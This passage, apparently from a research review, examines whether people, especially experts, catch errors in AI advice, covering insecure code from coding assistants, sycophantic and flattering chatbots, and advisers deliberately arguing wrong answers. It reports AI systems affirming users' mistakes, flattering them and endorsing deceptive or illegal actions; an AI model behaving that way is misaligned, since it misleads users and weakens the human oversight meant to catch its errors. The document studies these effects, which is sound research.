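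How the study counted rejections is a bigger problem. Its public sample made 7,020 identifications, half of them in easier rounds and about four in nine with AI advice. That gives about 1,560 easier identifications with AI advice, close to the 1,592 trials in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, so the participant had no reason to switch. If so, a person who mistook an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, and then received AI advice making the same mistake, would count as having correctly rejected the advice.

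Leaving out such trials would probably widen the gap between the groups. If participants' first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, and half of the advice was wrong, then members of the public gave up a right answer for wrong advice about 35% of the time, and cadets about 10%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft. The same counting problem affects the finding that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, because those "rejections" would include people who were already right and kept their answer.

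Serving personnel may be more wary of AI than these results suggest. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. The personnel tended to resist the system's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Their resistance does not show that they could tell which recommendations were wrong.

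### From instruments to written advice

People who use chatbots probably lose attention in the same way. A lawyer who is reading the fiftieth contract summary of the week and has calls to return is in much the same position as an air traffic controller whose conflict detector has worked all morning. A language model can also cause omission errors, for example when its contract review leaves out a dangerous clause.

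Written advice is usually harder to check, though. In Skitka's experiments, the gauges and map were always accurate and visible, so even a novice could have spotted a wrong instruction by glancing at them. An overseer reading a proposed diagnosis or legal argument rarely has such a reliable reference. They may need to find a source, understand it and decide whether it supports the claim, all of which takes subject knowledge. Expertise could therefore matter more for written advice than it did in those experiments.

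Unlike a bare alarm, written advice also comes with reasons. An expert can sometimes find a flaw in them, and can ask the model for its evidence. But a wrong answer can come with persuasive reasons, as lay people's trouble with explanations in the skin study showed. A model's reliability also varies by topic, so an overseer who has seen it do well on common questions may trust it too much on an unusual one.

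The largest difference is that the automation in these experiments made only ordinary errors. A false fire warning would have surprised a pilot who thought the engine was fine, giving them a reason to check the instruments. A chatbot that agreed with a pilot's mistaken diagnosis of an engine problem would give them no such reason.

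## Do experienced programmers catch more of a coding assistant's errors?

Unlike most readers of written advice, a programmer can run the output and see what happens. Experience seems to help programmers get AI-written code working, but there is much less evidence that it helps them notice security faults, which usually leave a program running normally. Knowing about the particular fault may matter more than years in the job, but the studies are small, and none planted faults in AI-written code and compared how many of them novices and experts found.

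### What a passing test leaves out

Suppose a developer asks an AI assistant for an endpoint, a server address that receives requests from an app, so that users can update their profiles. The app sends a user ID, a new display name and a new biography, and the assistant's code updates the profile with that ID. The developer tries it on user 123, and the name changes correctly. But the code lacks an authorization check, meaning it never checks that the person sending the request is user 123, so anyone can change another user's profile by sending that user's ID.

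To expose this fault, the developer would have to log in as one user and try to edit another's profile, a test that would occur only to someone who had already thought of the fault. Running the code is an excellent way for even a novice to catch crashes and wrong totals. The student with the random forest in the debugging experiment had this kind of evidence on the screen. But when a safeguard is missing, a successful run may do harm if it persuades the developer to stop checking.

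AI-written tests don't solve this problem. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on building software by prompting an AI system, reports that AI-written tests often compile and pass but are weaker at detecting faults than tests written by people. If one model writes both the code and the tests, the tests may well not check for a safeguard that the code lacks.

### The first controlled experiments

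Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, five short programming tasks with security pitfalls. All 47 could search the web, and 33 could also use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex. The last two columns of the table show how often people with the assistant copied its output straight into their program.

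| Task | Secure answers, with assistant | Secure answers, without | Outputs copied, security experience | Outputs copied, no security experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a message | 21% | 43% | 9.2% | 22.4% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Add a database entry | 36% | 50% | 6.7% | 25.3% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

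People with the assistant wrote fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks, yet on every task they rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. In the folder task, the assistant's code usually checked only that a file's path began with the folder's name, but a path can begin that way and then use ".." to lead somewhere else. Participants who avoided the mistake either already knew about it or learned of it by searching the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with an assistant were less likely to search.

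Security training and general experience both seemed to help a little. Across all the tasks, participants who had not taken a security class had about half the odds of writing a secure answer (p = 0.049). Using the assistant was associated with a similar reduction (p = 0.056). Participants with more years of programming tended to write more secure answers (p = 0.059), but two who had programmed for over 40 years could account for much of that. On individual tasks, none of these effects was significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests. The analysis also pooled people with and without the assistant, so it doesn't measure who caught the assistant's errors.

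The copying figures come closer to measuring how often people caught errors. People with security experience copied far fewer of the assistant's outputs on the encryption and database tasks, but about as many as everyone else on the other three. This is consistent with training protecting people against the faults it covered. But copying is still an imperfect measure, because someone can copy an output and then fix it, or retype its mistake by hand.

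Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found less harm. They gave 58 students two weeks to program a shopping list in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Half had suggestions from a small Codex model, code-cushman-001. The rate of severe security bugs per line was at most 10% higher with the assistant. Students with the assistant wrote about 60% of their code themselves and introduced 63% of the bugs, so the assistant's code was about as faulty as their own.

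In a study by Sandoval and colleagues, one second-year student accepted a coding assistant's suggestion that passed the basic tests but had three weaknesses. The worst was that a long item name could overrun the memory set aside for it, and the only hint about the limit was a line at the top of the file. The researchers did not compare students by experience, so they cannot say whether a more advanced student would have spotted this flaw.

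The study's logs also show that programmers can turn down a suggestion without catching its error. Another common bug was storing a reference to an item's name instead of a copy, which fails if the program later frees that memory. Twenty-four assisted students had this bug in their finished code. The assistant had suggested it to them 230 times in total, and they had accepted it 53 times. Counting the other 177 suggestions as catches would give a catch rate of 77%, even though all of these students ended up with the bug. Some had written it themselves before the assistant suggested it, so the suggestion was unlikely to look wrong to them.

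In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), twelve programmers evaluated ChatGPT's answers to programming questions alongside answers written by people. They could run code and consult documentation, but they overlooked 39% of the wrong ChatGPT answers. Seven participants blamed their misses on the clear, logical-sounding explanations, and six on their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between knowing the topic and overlooking wrong answers, but with only 12 participants they could have missed a large one. Four participants said they had compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones, but most users of an assistant have nothing to compare its answers with.

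The models in these experiments date from 2021 to 2023, and ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5. Kabir and colleagues checked its answers to 517 questions and found errors in 52% of them. Current assistants make far fewer mistakes of this kind, so these studies are a poor guide to how much faulty code developers now receive. They are better evidence of how people respond to code that looks right.

### Professionals with a newer assistant

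Most of those participants were students. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues recruited 44 professional freelancers with at least a year of Java experience. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without any AI tool. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let an app read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The researchers told participants that they would be judged on both whether their code worked and whether it was secure.

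On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Developers with more programming experience were also more likely to succeed (p = 0.041), as were those who had used the same tools before.

None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, for example, nobody's code checked that the certificate belonged to the intended server, so an attacker could intercept the traffic with a certificate for another site. Because every program failed, the overall security ratings could not show whether experts made fewer mistakes. The counts of individual mistakes are a little more informative. Developers who had used the connection tools before were less likely to allow outdated encryption, but the difference was not statistically significant.

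Few of the developers realized that their code was insecure. They disagreed with the statement that they had solved the task securely in only three of 44 cases after working with Copilot and eight of 44 after working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers with less programming experience tended to judge the security of their code less accurately, but that was not statistically significant either.

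Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot, and both had rated their familiarity with security as high or very high. Their knowledge seems to have prompted them to check. One told Copilot to act as a security expert, but it still produced code that accepted any certificate. It fixed the fault when the developer asked it to double-check. The other asked for a security review of the Gmail code. Copilot advised encrypting stored credentials, but the developer finished without changing anything.

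### A junior developer and an authorization flaw

The profile endpoint described earlier comes from *From Preventive to Reactive*, for which Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched 14 of them code with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers chose from three tasks, one of which was to build the endpoint. None of the tasks mentioned security. More senior participants missed critical flaws, but a developer with about 18 months' experience immediately noticed that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request instead of from the login session. "Any user can update the profile," she said.

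The only other engineer to uncover an unstated security problem had three years' experience. After fixing a file-upload bug, he asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it raised denial-of-service attacks, which he said he had not thought of. Bappy and colleagues conclude that specific security knowledge and habits of checking matter more than seniority or familiarity with AI.

That reading is plausible, but the study is too small to establish it, since only six engineers attempted the endpoint. Of the five who did not catch the flaw, three had four or five years' experience and two had one year. Nobody in the study had more than five years' experience, so the results don't cover programmers with decades of practice. Even the overall result, two catches among 14 people, is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 43%. The AI also wrote different code for each person, so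 they did not all face the same faults.

Observations like these show how errors get caught better than they show how often. The junior developer found the flaw because she knew what ought to establish a user's identity and saw that it was missing, not by running the program. Everyone's instructions specified that the app would send a user ID, so the AI had built roughly what they described, and noticing the flaw meant questioning the request as well as the code. A similar problem arises when an assistant follows a mistaken assumption in a developer's own request.

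Engineers who knew about a kind of fault also did not always mention it. They were interviewed about security just before the coding task, which should have put them on alert, yet none included a security requirement in their first prompt, not even those who had just described relevant vulnerabilities. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) argues that if the human does not supply the requirement, "the generator's default is what ships". Some of the lapses may reflect the setting, since one engineer who was satisfied with his result said he would not have been satisfied with it in his actual job.

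### Who says they check the code

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 54 professional developers, 54 novices and 54 people with no programming background, all of whom used AI to generate code. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality and agreed that it can look correct while hiding problems. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never checked it had no programming background. Surveys can reach more people than observation studies, but these answers are self-reported.

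When something went wrong, people with no programming background were also more likely than professionals to ask the AI for another attempt instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. Fawzy and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in other habits, such as running code without checking it first or trusting code they didn't fully understand.

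People who spent more hours a week coding without AI checked AI-generated code more often and relied less on asking the AI to try again. These hours predicted checking better than which group people belonged to. Once the researchers accounted for them and for how long and how heavily people had used AI to code, group no longer made a significant difference. Regular practice may help people stay able to read code critically, but careful people may also prefer to write more of it themselves.

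The group labels were also unreliable. Of the 96 participants whose answers the researchers could match, 25 classified their own experience differently when asked again four weeks later. The survey also did not test whether checking led anyone to find a fault. Most developers in the Mousavi experiment who believed their code was secure would presumably have said they had checked it.

### Planted bugs and longer looks

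Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, planted bugs in AI-written code on a much larger scale, in an introductory programming course with 917 students. The students described what a program should do, and GPT-4o-mini wrote it. When the program was correct, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug, such as a loop that started in the wrong place. After a planted bug, students were more likely to edit the code directly, and to succeed on their next attempt, than after a failure caused by their own prompt.

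These students knew something was wrong because the researchers had warned them about errors and the system showed them failed tests, so the experiment measured repair more than detection. It suggests that beginners can often fix a small fault once a test exposes it, which makes good tests especially valuable to people with little experience. It does not show how many students would have found the same fault in code that passed every test, or how experienced programmers would have done.

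*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of software engineers, found that reviewers looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated but did not review it more thoroughly. Some changed their approach, for example by focusing on whether the logic was correct or by using the prompt as a guide. A company that measured only review time could therefore conclude that its engineers were being more careful with AI-written code when they were no more likely to find its faults.

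### When agents write more than anyone reads

These findings apply only if somebody reads the code. AI agents can now plan, write and revise changes across many files with little human help, so the amount of code can grow much faster than the number of reviewers. The experiments above used short programs and did not measure how many faults people catch under those conditions.

The audit in the Sandoval study gives a rough idea of how long it takes to read code closely. Three researchers spent 66 person-hours looking for security bugs in 63 programs. Most were written by the students, and those averaged a little over 260 lines. That is about 250 lines per person-hour. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 lines a day from a team of agents would take five people working full time. Ordinary reviews are quicker but probably less likely to find a subtle memory error.

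Suppose a single reviewer can read only a fifth of those lines. If faults were spread evenly, an expert who recognizes 80% of the faults they read would catch 16% of the total, and a novice who recognizes 40% would catch 8%. If the expert knew where to look and chose a fifth of the code that contained 60% of the faults, they would catch 48%. In practice, that might mean reading the login and permissions code closely and skimming the rest. The engineers in the Bappy study did not clearly do this, since they placed similar trust in routine and security-critical code.

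Having another AI system review the code would leave people less to read, but they would still need expertise. According to *Vibe Coding*, AI systems find bugs more reliably than they fix them, and they are worst at telling which of the problems they report are real. Someone still has to decide which warnings to act on, and a reviewer who doesn't understand a reported problem may dismiss a real bug or approve an unnecessary change. Automatic tests can check rules that people have written down, such as that one user can never edit another's profile, but someone has to know that the rule is needed.

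Agents may also weaken knowledgeable programmers' habit of checking. One engineer with four years' experience told Bappy and colleagues that AI tools had made him lazy, and that "security considerations take a backseat in my head". He preferred to approve an agent's changes one at a time instead of in batches. This lets him object to each one, but only if he keeps reading them after hundreds have turned out to be fine.

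## What happens when the wrong answer agrees with or flatters the user?

Programmers who know about a security flaw can disagree with code that contains it, but they have no reason to disagree when a chatbot repeats their own mistake. When Bo and colleagues set up a chatbot to agree with everything, students made almost no progress on their task, and most didn't notice the agreement. Chatbots that agree less completely seem to do much less harm. It is unclear whether experts cope better, because the experiments recruited students and members of the public and measured their knowledge with little more than short quizzes and self-ratings.

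### A chatbot that never corrected anyone

Bo and colleagues gave 24 undergraduates two faulty programs to repair, the random forest and another that predicted the quality of wines. Each student spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, using a sycophantic chatbot for one and a corrective chatbot for the other. They first wrote down what they thought was wrong, and the researchers encouraged them to share these ideas with the chatbot. A separate model, which had the solutions, read each message and listed the student's likely misconceptions. Both chatbots received this list, but only the sycophantic one had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs and never correct them. The other tended to correct the mistakes.

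Each repaired program's score measured how well it classified new data. On average, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot's result was not significantly better than leaving the program alone, and the scores varied so much that some students must have made their program worse.

Students' questions to the sycophantic and corrective chatbots contained misconceptions at similar rates, and they followed both chatbots' advice about equally often. But they spent 47.4% of their working time over-relying on bad advice from the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the corrective one. One student asked about a problem that did not exist, received code to fix it, and spent several messages trying to get that code to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

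The students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, on a scale from certainly false to certainly true. The corrective chatbot made their wrong beliefs significantly more accurate, while the sycophantic chatbot left them roughly unchanged. Bo and colleagues describe this as reinforcing misconceptions, but the false beliefs did not become significantly stronger. Most of the harm seems to have come from students acting on mistakes that nobody had pointed out.

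The performance gap also doesn't show how much sycophancy hurt performance compared with working alone, because every student had a chatbot. The list of misconceptions made GPT-4.1, the model behind both chatbots, more corrective than usual. The comparison is therefore between an unusually agreeable chatbot and one that was close to a tutor with the answer sheet.

In interviews, 17 of the 24 students (71%) did not identify the sycophancy. Twelve of them noticed no difference between the chatbots, and five mentioned unrelated differences such as formatting. Students rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although they said the corrective one gave them more alternative ideas. Some blamed themselves. One student thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because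 they hadn't asked for any.

Removing the sycophancy didn't help everyone. One student told the corrective chatbot that the random forest could not be overfitting because it used only six features. The chatbot correctly said that the forest was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because of it.

### When the chatbot also gives the other side

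In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested a more typical chatbot, one that was not told to withhold every correction, on 1,510 US adults. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how much tax an invented person owed. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or first talked to the chatbot for about three minutes. The opening message, which they could edit, told the chatbot which way they leaned.

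The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was about as sycophantic as the average of the 54 other models tested. Yet it moved people away from their first leanings. Without a chat, people who leaned towards a high answer and those who leaned towards a low one ended up about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would widen.

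Some conversations used a second version of the chatbot, instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning. With this version, 77% of the considerations supported the leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chat. The extra sycophancy cancelled the effect of the advice but didn't push people further towards the side they had started on.

These results are compatible with the debugging experiment. Even the more sycophantic version devoted nearly a quarter of its considerations to the other side, whereas the debugging chatbot was told never to offer an alternative perspective. One overlooked point may change a decision that someone has only just started thinking about. The students had a harder problem and had already written down their theories.

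A person who moves away from a first leaning may be abandoning a right answer rather than catching an error. But on tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic version raised people's certainty by more and reduced their errors by less, although the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis.

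The averages also combine people who first leaned toward the right answer with people who first leaned toward the wrong one. A chatbot could improve accuracy overall while persuading some people to keep a wrong answer. To count sycophantic errors, researchers would need to look only at people who started out wrong and whose chatbot agreed with them.

### Wrong advice with and without feedback

Users who can't see sycophancy in a single conversation might still learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps misleading them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be at the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI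 adviser and answered those again.

On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, so that question measures persuasion, not sycophancy. The table shows how many participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | First answer to final question | Feedback after each question | Adviser always right before | Adviser half right before | Adviser never right before |
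|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low confidence | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Low confidence | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | High confidence, correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | High confidence, correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | High confidence | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In the third experiment the adviser was always wrong on the final question, so the acceptance rates below are false approval rates. With feedback, participants accepted the wrong answer 67% of the time from an adviser that had been right four times, and 21% of the time from one that had been wrong four times. Feedback taught them whom to trust, but it also made them worse at catching the reliable adviser's first mistake. Without feedback, they accepted the wrong answer 38% of the time from the adviser that had been right four times and 48% of the time from the one that had been wrong four times, but this difference could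 be due to chance.

Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line message stating which answer was correct. Across all conditions, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

In the third experiment, participants without feedback could partly tell the adviser's true answers from its false ones. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first four questions, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Yet rejecting false answers did not make them more suspicious of the adviser on the fifth question. They had only their own opinion that the adviser was wrong, and they may not have been sure enough of it to distrust the adviser.

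A sycophantic chatbot could make this problem worse. In a 2021 experiment that Jones and colleagues cite, Pescetelli and Yeung found that people without feedback put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. Jones and colleagues removed agreement as a cue by having every adviser agree with the participant on exactly two of the first four questions. A sycophantic chatbot would agree on all four, and a user who was wrong about all of them would have even less reason to doubt it than these participants had to doubt their advisers.

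#### Confidence in right and wrong answers

People who were surer of their first answer were harder to persuade in every experiment, but mainly when that answer was right. Jones and colleagues estimate that the adviser would persuade 82% of people who were right and 50% confident, but 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. For people who were wrong, the estimates were 83% and 77%. People who are confidently right can probably recall more reasons that hold up in an argument than people who are confidently wrong.

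This is fairly good news for ordinary errors, because confident people didn't simply refuse to change their minds. It helps less with sycophantic errors. When the AI agrees with a confidently wrong user, nobody challenges the user's reasons, so their weakness isn't exposed. Such users are common too. Among answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult questions.

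### Flattery and tone

Chatbots can also flatter users while arguing for a wrong answer, and the evidence on whether this makes the answer more convincing is mixed. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in every conversation. When the AI adviser flattered a participant in its first message, the odds that it eventually changed their mind were about 2.5 times as high as when it didn't. This held after the researchers accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation, including whether they disagreed.

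However, the study didn't assign which participants the adviser would flatter, so the adviser may have been more complimentary to those who already sounded open to persuasion. The flattery also came with an argument against the participant's answer, so the result doesn't show how praise affects people when a chatbot agrees with them.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared how well the balance of arguments, the chatbot's agreement and its flattery predicted whether people moved away from their first leaning. The balance of arguments was the best predictor and flattery the weakest, though this was also a correlation. Both results could be true if praise makes people more receptive to whatever comes next, since a chatbot that praises people and then agrees with them gives them nothing new to accept.

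Affirmation can change behaviour even when there is no factual question to get wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or were illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the study's 2025 preprint compared a sycophantic chatbot with an anti-sycophantic one, not with people who used no AI. Some of the gap may therefore be a benefit of the anti-sycophantic chatbot rather than harm from the sycophantic one, as in the debugging experiment.

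Agreement may also keep people coming back for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), most of the 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with an AI system over three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic system became almost as inclined to ask AI for advice as to ask friends and family. Feeling understood explained much of this shift, while greater certainty did not. If sycophancy builds trust this way, expertise may offer little protection, because specialists can enjoy feeling understood as much as anyone.

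Users do not always prefer more sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Some students in the debugging experiment said they treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning sign in everyday use, and one said "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude". Others found friendliness encouraging. These stated preferences may not predict much, since the same students rated the two chatbots in their experiment as equally reliable.

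#### A chatbot that matched the user's personality

The experiment that comes closest to testing tone and expertise together is about investments. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people with stock market experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies, discuss the ranking with a chatbot and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it adapted its style to their personality, for example by using exclamation marks and an energetic tone with extraverts. For half the participants, chosen independently of the first half, it tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job and income.

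Matching the style had no reliable effect on decisions or on what people thought of the chatbot. Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, although the companies, evidence and recommendation were the same. People noticed the greater influence, but they did not rate the chatbot as more correct or more trustworthy.

The style condition adjusted punctuation, hedging and the length of replies, but it did not flatter participants by praising their rankings. The chatbot also usually disagreed with the participant, since its assigned ranking matched theirs in only 35 of 240 cases. The null result suggests that a familiar manner alone does little to change minds, but it is not evidence about the effect of praise.

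Those chance matches are more informative about sycophancy than the style condition. The researchers rotated through all six possible rankings, so whether the chatbot agreed with a participant was luck. People whose rankings were closer to the chatbot's gained more confidence from the conversation (the correlation between distance and confidence gain was −0.25) and thought its advice more correct, as the earlier research on human advisers would predict. A sycophantic chatbot would match its answer to each user's, so it would produce the same effect in everyone.

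In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, confidence fell slightly, by 8 points, on the early questions where the adviser agreed with the participant. But the researchers had picked questions that people were already very sure about, with an average confidence of 87%, so confidence had little room to rise.

### Do more knowledgeable users resist better?

Rahman and colleagues also compared 88 people who called themselves advanced or expert investors with 152 who called themselves beginners or intermediate. The less experienced group felt more influenced by the chatbot (5.1 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale) and gained about twice as much confidence from talking to it. They also changed their rankings more often (52.0% against 38.6%), but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers found no reliable sign that expertise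 changed the effect of either kind of personalisation.

This is modest evidence that people with more experience are harder to sway, but the task had no correct ranking, so it doesn't show whether they catch more errors. A self-described expert who kept their first ranking may have had good reasons or been stubborn. Only nine people chose the top category, and the analysis was exploratory.

The questions that Jones and colleagues used did have correct answers. Participants who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability were more accurate and more confident at the start, but they were not detectably better at resisting the adviser, either in any one subject or overall. In probability, those who rated themselves higher were slightly easier to persuade, though this could easily be chance, given the number of comparisons.

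That finding is weaker than it looks. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", and most participants were undergraduates, so the experiments had hardly any real experts. The researchers also chose each person's final question based on how confident they were. Experts' main advantage is presumably that they are confidently right more often, and this procedure would have removed much of it by giving experts and novices questions they felt similarly sure or unsure about. The experiments therefore mainly tested whether experts argue better than equally confident novices, and in this sample they apparently did not.

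A liking for effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, was more useful. The adviser's success rate was about four percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in a participant's score on this trait. After correction for multiple comparisons, the association fell just short of significance for changed answers but remained significant for changes in confidence. In the skin study, participants who did better on reasoning puzzles also deferred less to the AI diagnosis. A person may need to know the subject to recognise a bad argument, but they also have to be willing to work through it.

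Neither result covers the case where the chatbot agrees with the user, but the debugging experiment does. Students who did better on its machine learning quiz were not significantly more likely to notice the sycophancy, and quiz scores had no clear relationship with how accurate students' beliefs were after using the chatbots. But the study had no expert group, and with 24 students and a five-question quiz it could have missed a large effect. One student thought experts would do better, saying wrong information is easy to identify "if you are well-versed in the field". That is plausible for a field's basics, but less obviously true of the mistakes that well-versed people make themselves.

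Experience with chatbots might matter more than knowledge of the subject. Bo and colleagues found that sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of students who used language models heavily. Their estimates imply a loss of about 22 points for lighter users and about 4 for heavier users, on a scale from −100 to 100. But their statistical model had no separate term for how much students used language models, so heavier users may simply have learned more from both chatbots. Heavier users were also no better at noticing the sycophancy. If experience did protect them, it may have given them habits, such as asking for alternatives, without making them able to say what was wrong with the chatbot.

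In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their first leanings after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Here, a better understanding of the task does not seem to explain the movement, and may even have reduced it. In the 9% of cases where participants had made a mistake on a question about the instructions, the chatbot narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 in the rest. The difference could be due to chance, or people who understood less may have had more to learn from the advice.

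### When the user claims to be an expert

The user's expertise might also change what the chatbot says. A chatbot that reads "I'm a cardiologist, and I think this is pericarditis" has some reason to take the opinion seriously, because cardiologists are usually right about heart conditions. But if it defers too easily, it will correct the specialist less than it would a beginner on questions the specialist gets wrong.

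Suppose a model agrees with half of the false beliefs of self-described beginners and 90% of those of self-described specialists. A beginner who is wrong on 40 of 100 questions would receive 20 sycophantic errors and 20 corrections. A specialist who is wrong on 10 would receive nine sycophantic errors and one correction. The specialist would still end up with fewer wrong answers, but the model would agree with them on 99 of the 100 questions, so they would learn almost nothing from its agreement.

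These numbers are hypothetical, and the experiments above do not show how much real models defer to credentials. Neither Bo and colleagues nor Conlon and Schwardmann varied what users said about their qualifications. Rahman and colleagues did give the chatbot some participants' occupations and education, but they had fixed its recommendation beforehand, so those details could not change it. A specialist can avoid the problem fairly easily by describing the case without mentioning a job title or a preferred answer, and giving an opinion only after the model has answered.

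## Do experts also reject advice that is right?

A specialist benefits from a chatbot's honest second opinion only if they accept it when it is right, and often they don't. In several experiments, people with relevant training rejected more wrong advice than novices did, but they also rejected more right advice, and some ended up less accurate as a result. Part of an expert's higher catch rate can therefore come from distrusting advice in general rather than from recognizing which advice is wrong.

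### Distrust and discrimination

An overseer who rejects 60% of an AI system's answers at random will catch about 60% of its errors without knowing anything about the subject, but will also reject about 60% of its right answers. A better test of knowledge than the share of errors caught is discrimination, which means accepting right advice more often than wrong advice. The random overseer accepts about 40% of each and so shows no discrimination, and the same is true of an overseer who accepts everything.

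Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, provides a standard measure:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the overseer accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, and an overseer who accepts 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 1.5. The theory measures a person's general tendency to accept or reject advice separately, so a sceptic and an enthusiast can have the same d′.

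*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. When the AI system disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They could tell right advice from wrong a little, but they mostly kept their first answer either way. The AI systems were right in 77% of cases, so people lost accuracy by keeping their own answers so often.

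Telling people to be more suspicious doesn't seem to help. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify abstract shapes or judge whether images were real. They told some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of AI advice. Those participants accepted wrong advice 44.2% of the time, compared with 46.0% for the others, and gained slightly less from right advice.

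Distrust is even less use against sycophantic errors, because an overseer who rejects one falls back on the same mistaken belief.

### Tutors and non-tutors with the same advice

In Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), *AI Knows Best?*, 47 trained tutors and 48 people without that training judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Effective praise is specific and credits effort, so "good job" doesn't count. GPT-4 labelled each example as effective or not and was right 80% of the time. The table shows the results when participants saw only the label, with their unaided accuracy for comparison.

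| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Right labels accepted | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 66.0% | 75.5% |

The tutors caught 34.0% of the AI's errors on average, and the non-tutors caught 24.5%, but the two groups were about equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones (d′, calculated from the group averages, is about 0.4 for both). The tutors seem to have caught more errors because they were more reluctant to agree with the AI, which also made them reject more right labels. Both groups would have done better by accepting every label.

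The difference in accuracy in the table could be due to chance. When GPT-4 also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the difference was larger and statistically significant, with tutors 70.7% accurate and non-tutors 76.2%.

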